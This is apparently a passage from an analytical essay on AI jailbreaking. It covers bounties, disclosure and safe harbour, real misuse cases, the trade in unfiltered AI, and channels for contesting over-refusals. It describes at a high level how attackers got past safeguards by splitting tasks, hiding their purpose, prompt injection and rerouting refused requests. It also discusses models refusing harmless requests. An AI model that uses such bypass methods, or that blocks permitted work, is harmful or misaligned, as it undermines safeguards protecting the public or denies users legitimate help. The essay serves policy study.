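The results of a bounty also depend on who takes part. Cunningham and colleagues report that, for one of the intermediate designs, no bounty participant found a jailbreak that answered every question in nearly full detail. In a footnote, they add that expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The bounty result alone would have made the system look safer than it was.

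Barton-Cooper and Gleave's third objection is that there is no safe way to report. In biology, this applies to anyone whom OpenAI or Anthropic does not admit to its bounty program, or who refuses to sign the NDA. They say they often had to contact people they knew at the companies. They suspect that fear of lawsuits makes some developers reluctant to acknowledge reports, because a written record of a known danger could help someone prove negligence. This is plausible, but they do not show that it explains any particular company's silence.

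### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organisation to handle reports. It would accept them year-round, grade them by a common standard, and tell every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited period for repairs, it would help the finder publish and would pay them a reward from a fund that the developers finance. They take the idea from the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated repairs of software flaws since 1988.

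The organisation would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long the fixes took. These figures would be useful, but they could also encourage developers to over-block, because a company could improve all three by refusing more requests, and the figures would not show how many of those requests were harmless. Publishing each model's rate of wrongful refusals as well would largely solve this.

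In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They found that many researchers did not know where to send a report. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports, and the forms ranged from 7 fields to 53. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues think this confusion is one reason so many jailbreaks end up on social media.

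Their own tool, also called FLARE-AI, produces a single report that the user can send to several developers, security bodies and incident databases. It has six required questions and shows others only if they are relevant. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* says that reports can go to the CERT Coordination Center, whose experts review them and contact the affected companies if necessary. The tool was still a demonstration when it came out in July 2026. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, say that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly.

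FLARE-AI might accept some reports of over-refusal. Its definition of a flaw includes behaviour that violates a developer's explicit or implicit policy and has undesirable effects. Refusing a request that the developer's rules allow arguably fits this definition. A refusal under an overbroad rule fits less well, because the model is following the policy. Either way, the tool offers no payment, and security experts would probably give such reports low priority.

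### Legal risk and safe harbour

People who test a model without an invitation also take a personal risk. Usage policies generally forbid trying to produce harmful content, even in order to report it. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) write that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Researchers also feared lawsuits. Some shared their findings with only a few people or chose less sensitive subjects.

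Longpre and colleagues propose two protections. With a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who do good-faith research and follow its disclosure rules. With a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts for that research. A researcher who loses access cannot continue the work, even if nobody sues. To stop companies from favouring friendly researchers, the proposal would let universities or non-profits decide who qualifies, or at least give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025), written on behalf of 34 authors, renewed the call for protection.

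Anthropic's legal safe harbour may not cover jailbreaks. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) promises no legal action against people who, "in our sole determination", follow the policy in good faith. It excludes adversarial testing of models from its scope but invites people to email the company about jailbreaks, so a tester who does so cannot be sure that the promise protects her. The promise also doesn't include keeping her account open.

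This protection would be even harder to use for a protest. Anthropic requires reports to be unconditional and free of threats, so a jailbreaker who wrote "loosen this rule or I will publish" would lose the safe harbour. That requirement is reasonable, since otherwise the company would have to protect people who blackmailed it. But it means anyone who wants legal protection has to hand over the jailbreak and let Anthropic decide what to do about the rule.

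## What tolerated or rewarded circumvention costs

People have bypassed AI models' safeguards to commit extortion, plan attacks and make sexual images of strangers. Anyone who wants developers to tolerate public jailbreaks has to address these cases. But tolerance is to blame for a case only if a publicly shared jailbreak helped cause it and the offender could not just as easily have used something else. Both conditions seem to hold in fewer cases than one might expect.

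### Criminals, spies and weapons engineers

The fullest account by a developer is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic picked the most notable cases, so they do not show how common misuse is. The report does not connect any of the cyber, weapons or biology cases to a publicly posted jailbreak, although an attacker could easily have read a forum without Anthropic finding out.

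Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to leak it, committed some of the worst thefts. They took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. They also used AI agents for nearly all the work of stealing data that belonged to about 200 corporate customers of another company. They stole their victims' API keys, the codes that let a program use a paid model, and ran further attacks at the victims' expense. Anthropic explains in detail how they got access to Claude but says little about how they got past its refusals, so it is hard to tell how much the refusals hindered them.

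Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had jailbroken Claude and used it to attack about 30 organisations, a few of them successfully. Anthropic did not say that the jailbreak came from a public post.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks too, but they don't describe a case. In October 2025 OpenAI described Russian-speaking criminals who openly asked ChatGPT for malicious code. When it refused, they got it to write innocuous components and assembled these themselves. One Russian-speaking extortionist in Anthropic's report used prompt injection, not a jailbreak. After trying to get at least $1.5 million for one victim's data, this person tricked an AI vendor's testing system into handing over its API keys.

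Anthropic says that none of the cyber operations in these cases depended on a technique new to defenders, but that AI did work that used to take a team. One intruder went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. That speed is a real capability gain, although OpenAI's October 2025 report likewise concluded that attackers were adding AI to old methods to work faster and were not gaining new abilities.

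Organisation may matter more to these attackers than a single clever prompt. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that how well users orchestrated the AI's work distinguished the most dangerous from the rest, and that technical skill no longer did.

Engineers in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but the engineers concealed what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions. They test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon, and nobody is known to have been hurt.

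In biology, people often got around the refusals without a jailbreak. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request involving a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came through a platform that gave researchers covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform's developer had built a way to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic does not claim that these scientists meant any harm, and such research can also help people develop vaccines.

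A bird flu researcher spent weeks using Claude in the same period, but the classifiers kept the work on two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that those models provided mostly clerical help. This is decent evidence that a strong filter can limit what a determined user gains, even if it doesn't make the user stop.

### Boko Haram

The most detailed evidence about terrorists comes from Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge, who studied Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency based in northeast Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that the study draws on 57 interviews with 27 former members. They named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek among the tools they had used. The interviews took place in summer 2025 and early 2026 (Juelich 2026, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*).

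These fighters learned jailbreaking in person. Members of the faction aligned with Islamic State described training sessions that foreign operatives held between 2023 and 2025, including one for 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. The trainers brought laptops and explained how to prompt and jailbreak AI models. When a model still refused, trained users could ask the trainers for help or switch accounts. ASIS's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* adds that the factions set up AI teams of five to 20 people, which tried other models when one refused. The trainers may have learned some of this from public forums, but nobody has shown this.

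Former members thought AI had helped them kill. One credited it with making their bombs more powerful. Another said the group lost 60 of 200 fighters in one deployment, then learned with AI's help that it sometimes made sense to send only 20. The study does not measure how much AI helped or claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. Some of the requests were for general information. The conflict has killed about 43,000 people since the early 2000s, according to ASIS, but there is no way to tell how many of the recent deaths involved a chatbot's advice.

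Most of the AI use in the study dates from 2024, and the companies told the New York Times that their safeguards had improved a lot since then. A US government test suggests that they had not improved enough. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, covertly asked Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini for help with attacks. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that every platform's safeguards reacted, for instance by refusing or suspending an account. Investigators got past all of them with common techniques, and each platform produced a plan in under 12 hours. GAO consulted experts on whether the plans would work, but that doesn't show whether a terrorist could have put together an equally good plan without AI.

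Some would-be attackers may not need a jailbreak. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes tests from late 2025 in which researchers posed as people planning shootings and bombings. The chatbots gave them "actionable assistance" about 75% of the time. Claude did much better than average, discouraging violence in 76% of cases.

CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects the effect of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", and warns that speculation about worst cases has shaped many claims about it. Boko Haram fits the cumulative pattern reasonably well. Its fighters were killing people long before they had chatbots, and they seem to have become somewhat more effective at it since.

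### Sexual images of real people

Public sharing contributed directly to harm on r/ChatGPTJailbreak, where users helped one another use Gemini to undress women in photographs. One user turned a woman's picture into a deepfake, and she might never have been targeted if the forum had not existed.

In February 2025, Microsoft said that a network it calls Storm-2139 had used stolen credentials to get into AI services, altered what the services would do, and resold the access with instructions for producing forbidden material. Customers used the services to make intimate images of celebrities without consent. The network shared its method with paying customers instead of publishing it as a protest.

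A safeguard can prevent harm even when a determined offender has an alternative, because many offenders won't go to much trouble. So the two jailbreaks could add to the harm even though "nudify" apps already did the same job. Around New Year 2026, users of X found that Grok would undress people in photographs in reply to an ordinary public request, mostly with no jailbreak. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Not all of the three million showed real people, and nudify apps had been around for years, but making the same thing free and easy evidently led to a great deal more of it.

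### The trade in unfiltered AI

Jailbreaking now has a commercial side. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* describes findings by Open Measures, a company that tracks online threats. Ryan Aliapoulios, who wrote the research, said jailbreaking used to be a "niche community interest". He found that people discover jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram, and mostly use X for promotion. Hobbyists and criminals therefore share at least some platforms. Breaking a chatbot's rules can also be legal, which makes it harder to tell which participants are criminals.

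Some sellers offer mainstream models with their safeguards disabled. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* reports that a tool offered on the criminal site BreachForums in February 2025 was apparently Grok with added instructions to ignore its guardrails. Kriminal.ai, which Todd covered in August 2026, works in much the same way. It promises customers "no filters, no guardrails", Google indexes the site, and its five price levels are public. Researchers at the security company ThreatDown found that it had no model of its own and was renting access to one they tied to Grok.

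These sellers depend on jailbreaks that the developer can patch and accounts it can close. The seller of Luciferus, an uncensored chatbot that the security company Sophos found advertised on a hacking forum on 24 August 2026, offers a way round this. As Markovic explains, a service that never had safeguards cannot lose its customers to a patch. The seller claims that Luciferus uses a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos could not confirm this and thinks, with low confidence, that it runs on Qwen, a family of models that Alibaba gives away. Luciferus costs $35 to $75 a month on the forum and $22 to about $47 on its own website. When Sophos asked the cheapest version for a simple program to control someone else's computer remotely, the chatbot supplied code, which Sophos did not run.

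Buyers often lose out in this trade. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* quotes a Sophos executive saying that scammers frequently cheat other would-be scammers. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that claimed to sell discounted access to Claude but gave customers a different model, along with software that stole their login details. Some of these customers were looking for a cheap subscription. The group then sold the stolen details to other resellers.

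### Whether open-weight models make jailbreaks unnecessary

Luciferus points to a common reply to worries about jailbreaks. Anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the trained model) and remove its refusals, or find a copy with them already removed. If offenders can do this, publishing a jailbreak for ChatGPT gives them nothing new.

There is much truth in this. Cisco Talos, a security research group, says uncensored models are "quite easy to find". SC Media's *Dark web AI service abuses legitimate open-source models* describes Nytheon AI, a criminal service whose makers assembled its six main tools from existing models. So a jailbreak of a leading commercial model probably adds little for someone who wants phishing emails, simple malware or explicit stories.

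But criminals go to a lot of trouble to reach the commercial models. The extortionist who stole the AI vendor's keys tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased version of Claude, and all of them failed. The covert biology platform had a more permissive model available but kept using Claude for the tasks Claude didn't refuse. When the security company ReliaQuest reviewed criminal forums, it found people both jailbreaking commercial models and moving to uncensored open-weight ones. They mainly wanted to use something that already existed, because that was cheaper and more reliable than building their own. Running a large model also takes expensive hardware, and a cell in a camp in northeast Nigeria can much more easily pay for a subscription.

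The reply is therefore weakest for tasks that only the best models can do. If open-weight models trail the best commercial ones by six months, a jailbreak of a new commercial model can give an attacker capabilities that open-weight models will lack for about six months. Defenders have also had the least time to prepare during those months.

Open-weight models also reduce the benefits of jailbreaking. If ChatGPT refuses to write a novelist's violent scene, she can use the same uncensored model that a criminal would, so she too has less need for a published jailbreak. Anyone who argues that jailbreaks do no harm because the material is available elsewhere should accept that they also help honest users less than it seems, for the same reason.

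### Indirect costs

A published jailbreak most helps people who could not have found one themselves. A state spy agency or a terrorist group with its own trainers would manage without it, but an angry teenager might not. Staff at Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, told the German broadcaster DW that they had seen extremists on Telegram sharing prompts, coordinating ways to get the answers they wanted and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Published techniques can also be more useful in combination. Research by either Barton-Cooper or Gleave found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple methods that were already public.

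Rewards could also draw in more attackers. One of the extortionists in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had also broken into and extorted. The same attacker seems to have studied other people's bounty reports to plan intrusions. The bounties were for ordinary security flaws, and the claim comes from a criminal, but a jailbreak bounty could attract the same sort of person.

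On the other hand, bounties compete with the black market. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic's warning that people who find jailbreaks may sell them if no legitimate channel pays well. At the top Luciferus forum price of $75 a month, a seller would need 56 subscribers for a year to take in slightly more than OpenAI's $50,000 reward, and a patch could end the business at any time. The bounty therefore looks like the better deal for a rare universal jailbreak. OpenAI does not pay for minor jailbreaks, so its bounty does not compete with the black market for those.

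Patching a jailbreak can block more harmless requests for everyone, as Anthropic's patch did after the Fable 5 bypass. Misuse also makes honest complaints about over-refusal less credible. The developer of the covert biology platform had Claude write much of the code that diverted forbidden requests to other models, and told it the job was to reduce over-refusal. An AI developer who has read about that case has reason to be suspicious of the next complaint about over-refusal in biology.

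Governments may react too. The Fable 5 bypass led to export controls within days, and GAO's tests will soon lead to hearings. Senator Maggie Hassan, who asked for the GAO investigation, will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reports that one of her first hearings will cover the risks of AI and ways to make it safer. GAO's investigators were not a jailbreak community, but they used common techniques, which are presumably common partly because people share them publicly. Hearings on terrorist attack plans probably won't persuade companies to refuse less.

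### Comparing the benefit with the cost

Whether a developer should tolerate a public jailbreak depends on sizes that differ enormously between subjects. A rough comparison needs only two products:

- Benefit = harmless requests unblocked per day × value of each × days by which the correction comes sooner
- Cost = malicious attempts per day × share with a real capability gain × harm from each of those × days until a patch

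Suppose a developer leaves every published jailbreak working for 30 days while it reviews the rule. The numbers below are invented. In the fiction column, the malicious attempts might be sexual stories about a classmate, and "gain" means harm that would not have happened without the jailbreak.

| | Dark fiction | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests unblocked per day | 200,000 | 2,000 |
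| Value of each | $0.10 | $20 |
| Days by which the correction comes sooner | 30 | 30 |
| Benefit | $600,000 | $1.2 million |
| Malicious attempts per day | 1,000 | 2 |
| Share with a real capability gain | 1% | 0.1% |
| Harm from each of those | $500 | $1 billion |
| Days until a patch | 30 | 30 |
| Cost | $150,000 | $60 million |

For fiction, the benefit is four times the cost. For biology, the cost is 50 times the benefit because a pandemic would do so much damage, even though attempts are rare and nearly all of them gain nothing. The $1 billion is an average that assumes one in 10,000 attempts with a real gain leads to a pandemic that does $10 trillion of damage. On these numbers, the chance that anybody gains anything in the 30 days is only about 6%, and the chance of a pandemic is about six in a million.

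The 30-day policy loses about $58 million when applied to both subjects but gains $450,000 when applied to fiction alone. Never tolerating any jailbreak avoids the loss but gives up the gain.

The developer could also patch every jailbreak immediately and still review the rule, since the benefit comes from correcting the rule. This makes sense unless the patch itself blocks too many harmless requests. In the fiction example, each day without a patch costs $5,000, so an immediate patch is worthwhile unless it blocks more than 50,000 extra harmless requests a day, a quarter as many as the rule already blocks. In the biology example, each day costs $2 million, and the limit is 100,000 extra harmless requests a day, 50 times as many as the rule already blocks.

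Both conclusions depend on numbers that nobody knows well. If the chance that a real gain leads to a pandemic were below two in a million instead of one in 10,000, tolerance would be the better policy in biology too. Few people would want to rely on such a precise estimate, and the harm from underestimating the chance could not be undone.

The benefit is also easy to exaggerate. In the fiction example, the jailbreak has to bring the correction forward by at least seven and a half days to offset the harm it does. By September 2026, people had been jailbreaking ChatGPT for sexual fiction for nearly four years, and the adult mode still had no launch date. If jailbreaks do not speed up corrections, their only benefit is whatever honest users get from them while they work.

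A developer could tolerate jailbreaks for fiction only if those jailbreaks unlocked nothing else. A universal jailbreak also works on requests for dangerous biological information, so the developer has to patch it as a biological risk, no matter how many of its users only wanted a horror story.

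## Ways to challenge a refusal without getting round it

When ChatGPT refuses a novelist's violent scene, the novelist can click the thumbs-down button, write to OpenAI, comment on the Model Spec or complain in public. None of these gives strangers a working jailbreak. But most of these channels hide the complaint from outsiders, and few guarantee a reply.

### Ratings and false-refusal reports

A thumbs-down is the easiest way to challenge a refusal, but it gives the developer the least information. Unless the user adds a comment, the developer can't tell whether she objected to the refusal, to a factual error or to the tone. Users don't get a reply to a rating, and developers mostly use ratings in bulk.

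User ratings can change a model. In April 2025 OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, then withdrew it within days because the model had started flattering people. The company thought the ratings had probably contributed. This influence is a reason not to treat ratings as votes on a refusal rule, since someone who was refused help altering a stranger's photograph would click thumbs-down too.

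Apple's Foundation Models framework lets programmers build the company's AI models into their apps. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, programmers complained about what the models refused. One could not get summaries of mainstream political news, or of any article about someone dying. Another, who was building a camping assistant, had more than half of the prompts blocked, including questions about purifying water and where to put a tent.

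An Apple employee apologised and asked developers to send in prompts that wrongly set off the guardrails, because real examples help Apple find gaps in its own tests. Developers file the prompt through Apple's bug-reporting tool, ideally with their language and region, which also affect the guardrails. The employee also pointed them to an official setting that relaxes the guardrails for tasks such as summarising news, which gave some of them an immediate solution.

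At least one silly refusal disappeared. In the third test version, the model would not name the capital of France, although it answered the same question about the fictional Gondor and Westeros. The developer guessed that real country names were triggering a filter for political topics. The fourth version answered both kinds of question. By then, developers had begun filing reports and Apple had confirmed that its framework team was investigating one of them, but the employee's appeal for prompts came later. Apple did not say what prompted the fix. A later post in the thread still describes frequent blocks on harmless song analysis in iOS 27, with identical requests sometimes getting different results.

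Anthropic offers something closer to an appeal against a single refusal, but only to some users. In September 2026 it accepted an account into its trusted-access programme for cybersecurity, and the recipient published the acceptance letter, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026). In the letter, Anthropic provides a form for reporting false positives and promises that staff "will review the specific block", but it sets no deadline and does not promise to report the outcome. OpenAI similarly tells approved cybersecurity users to contact support if it blocks a clearly defensive request, and to include the exact message, the model, the time and a short description of the task with sensitive details removed.

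Someone without approval usually gets an application form. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes asking Claude Code about new configuration options for Git, a tool that tracks changes to code, and getting an error message that linked to one. A writer at AppSec Santa (2026) got a similar message after asking how a worm that targeted Claude Code worked. The form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, lets people who think their work is legitimate ask for looser safeguards on their account. Even if Anthropic approves the application, the filter still blocks the same question for everyone else.

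### Public consultation

Consultation is the only private channel that deals directly with overbroad rules. Anyone can comment on OpenAI's Model Spec. In February 2025, OpenAI also put the text in the public domain and released the prompts it uses to test whether models follow it. Critics can therefore run the company's test themselves or rewrite a rule to show an alternative.

The effect of a comment is harder to see. OpenAI said its early pilot studies had led to some changes but didn't list them, and said it would stop announcing every new version in a blog post. In August 2025 it reported that it had surveyed about 1,000 people, compared their judgements with the Spec, and changed some passages where the two differed. This is better evidence of influence than any developer has given for ratings. But OpenAI chose the questions, and a general survey may include few people who have run into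 a particular refusal. A consultation on the Spec also doesn't cover the thresholds of safety classifiers, which cause many of the false positives.

### Appeals against bans

A person whose account has been suspended has more to lose than someone with one blocked request, and developers offer some ways to regain access. Anthropic suggests that people it suspends over their age complete an identity check and, if that doesn't work, file an appeal, according to Times of AI. The wait depends on how many people are appealing. According to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, someone who fails the check because of a blurry photo or an expired document can try again, then use a help form if they run out of attempts.

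These appeals suit a person whom the company has mistaken for a child. They are less suitable for a jailbreaker who admits breaking the rule but thinks the rule is wrong, because an appeal is normally about whether the company applied its policy correctly, and in this case it did.

### Trusted access

Trusted access lets a user argue about who she is instead of what the rule should be. Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes for cybersecurity and biology:

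| Programme | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cybersecurity, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic cybersecurity, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic cybersecurity, Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids |
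| Anthropic life sciences | Life science professionals | Professional biology research |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adult individuals | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some models |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest models, plus specialist cybersecurity models |
| OpenAI biology | Organisations | Approved biological research |

These programmes matter because the default safeguards are strict. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work.

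Applicants at least get a decision. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets a target of two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. It sets no target for Specialized Access, where the US government takes part in the review. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. OpenAI is less accommodating. It says its support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. When a technical fault in verification led the company to remove some people's Daybreak Blue access, it apologised and told them to reapply, but did not guarantee they would regain it.

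Individual applicants have to identify themselves. Anthropic asks for a passport or similar document and sometimes a live selfie. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI also checks government ID and now requires individuals to sign in with a physical security key. These are sensible precautions for accounts that criminals would like to steal, but they exclude anybody who wants to stay anonymous. Pliny the Liberator, for instance, would have to give up the pseudonym, at least to the company.

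The penetration tester who wanted to work without tricks may also be disappointed if she works alone, because individuals can get only Defense Access, which doesn't cover penetration testing. If she sets up a firm, it can qualify if it has an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw, or if it has been registered for a year and employs at least two certified testers. She would then need a second approval to test clients' systems. OpenAI normally gives individuals only Daybreak Blue, under which GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol refuse as much as they do for everyone else.

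Location can also rule people out, since Daybreak is not available in every region. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), in a version from earlier in October, says the company considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that somebody could force it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are understandable for capable models, but a hospital's security team can do little about its country's laws.

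Even an eligible user can get stuck between two companies. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a developer who used Claude through Cursor describes applying to Anthropic and being told to ask Cursor. Cursor's staff replied that they were still working on it. In a second thread, *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, they said the program was available to enterprise teams but not to people on individual plans.

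The biology programmes are narrower. By September 2026 Anthropic, in partnership with the US government, had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program. At that point it offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations. Anthropic now says the programme gives life science professionals its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. This should help with the protein-design tasks that Claude models refused in the study by Weidener and colleagues.

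OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open only to organisations whose research fits their institutional mission, and OpenAI can end their access at its sole discretion. The company runs a separate programme for selected institutions that already have contracts with it, and concedes in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards cause "high friction for some researchers". A university student can qualify through supervised teaching, but an amateur doing the same exercise at home cannot.

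None of these programmes covers fiction. Anthropic's cybersecurity approval leaves every other safeguard in place, and a novelist has no licence or employer to show that her scene is harmless. A hobbyist who is curious about malware has a similar problem, since the application asks applicants to describe their security work.

Trusted access may even weaken complaints about the general rule. Hirschman worried that the most demanding customers of Nigeria's railways left and stopped pressing for improvements. Security firms and research institutes are among the users best able to explain what a filter gets wrong, but once they have their own access, they have less reason to object on behalf of hobbyists.

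### Comparison with public jailbreaks

| | Private feedback | Trusted access | Public complaint | Public jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Releases no method | Some risk from misuse or stolen accounts | Releases no method | Strangers can use it until a patch |
| Speed | Usually unknown | Days or weeks for the applicant | From a day to never | Immediate, until a patch |
| Evidence about the request | Good with the prompt and purpose, poor from a rating alone | Good on who is asking and why | Good, since others can repeat the request | Shows the answer, but often not the purpose |
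| Publicity | None | None | Depends on who complains | Often high |
| Power to force an answer | None | A decision on the application only | Pressure on the company's reputation | Tends to force a patch, not a review of the rule |

The main advantages of public jailbreaks are publicity and immediate access to the answer. Immediate access is less useful than it seems to someone who wants the rule changed, because the developer is likely to address the vulnerability before the objection to the rule.

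The jailbreakers' best argument is that a developer can ignore private feedback without anyone knowing, while a public jailbreak is much harder to ignore. If 10,000 people report the same mistaken refusal, each person sees only their own report, and the company alone knows the total. Even Barton-Cooper's email about a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon got an automated reply, so a novelist who reports a refused murder scene is unlikely to get a better response.

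The pressure on the company comes from publicity, and a person can publish a complaint without publishing a bypass. Helton posted the error message and described the question that caused it, which is enough for readers to judge whether the block was reasonable. The programmers on Apple's forum did the same with questions about camping and the capital of France. Public criticism also made Anthropic reveal its hidden limits on AI research within a day, and no jailbreak is known to have played a part.

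This reply is good but incomplete. The researchers who objected to the hidden limits had large audiences, which most users don't. A jailbreak is also more newsworthy than a refusal to discuss tents. Some people would rather not publish their question, for example if it concerns their sexual health or a violent partner.

People could avoid some of these problems by pooling refused requests in a public list, without names, and sending each one several times, since the same request does not always get the same result. Such a list would be more persuasive than a single screenshot. Volunteers could also resend the requests after every update. Doing this would have helped to settle whether Gemini became stricter in August 2026.

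### A refusal-error report

A developer could make private complaints harder to ignore by adopting a standard report form and publishing the results. The user would submit the blocked request, the refusal and the purpose of the request. A reviewer would then choose one of four verdicts: the model misapplied a sound rule, the rule is too broad, the block is a deliberate precaution, or the refusal was right. The developer could count the deliberate precautions to estimate how often its safety margin blocks honest users.

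Most of the parts already exist somewhere:

| Part | Where something like it exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The blocked request | Apple's request for wrongly blocked prompts | An equally clear invitation to ordinary users |
| The user's purpose | Anthropic's and OpenAI's trusted-access applications | A version for fiction and everyday questions |
| A reviewer's verdict | Anthropic's false-positive form for approved cybersecurity users | A promise to tell the user the result |
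| A deadline | Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access | A target for reviewing individual blocks |
| Published totals | EU reporting rules for online platforms | Figures for refusals by AI models |

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large social networks, among others, to let users contest the removal of a post or the suspension of an account. They must also publish how many complaints they received, how long decisions typically took and how often they reversed them. Anthropic has published similar totals for appeals against account bans. The same three figures would make sense for chatbot refusals, even though a refusal differs from a deleted post.

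A company that receives 100,000 reports a month could not read each one carefully, but it could group reports with the same cause and issue one verdict for the group, much as bug bounty programs pay once for each flaw. It could also read a random sample of 400 reports, which would be enough to estimate, to within about five percentage points, what share of all reports were justified. At five minutes per report, this would take one person around 33 hours.

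Some users would lie about their purpose, so a reviewer would have to judge a request mainly by the harm the answer could do if misused. Detailed verdicts might also help attackers work out what a filter will let through. To limit this in sensitive subjects, the developer could tell the user only whether it had upheld the complaint, and publish totals by broad subject.

The company would still be judging its own refusals, unless an independent body such as the proposed clearing house for jailbreaks took on the work. The published totals are therefore the most important thing to insist on. People could learn from them, without using a jailbreak, that a developer had upheld 60% of complaints about medical questions and changed nothing for a year, and the developer would have to explain why.
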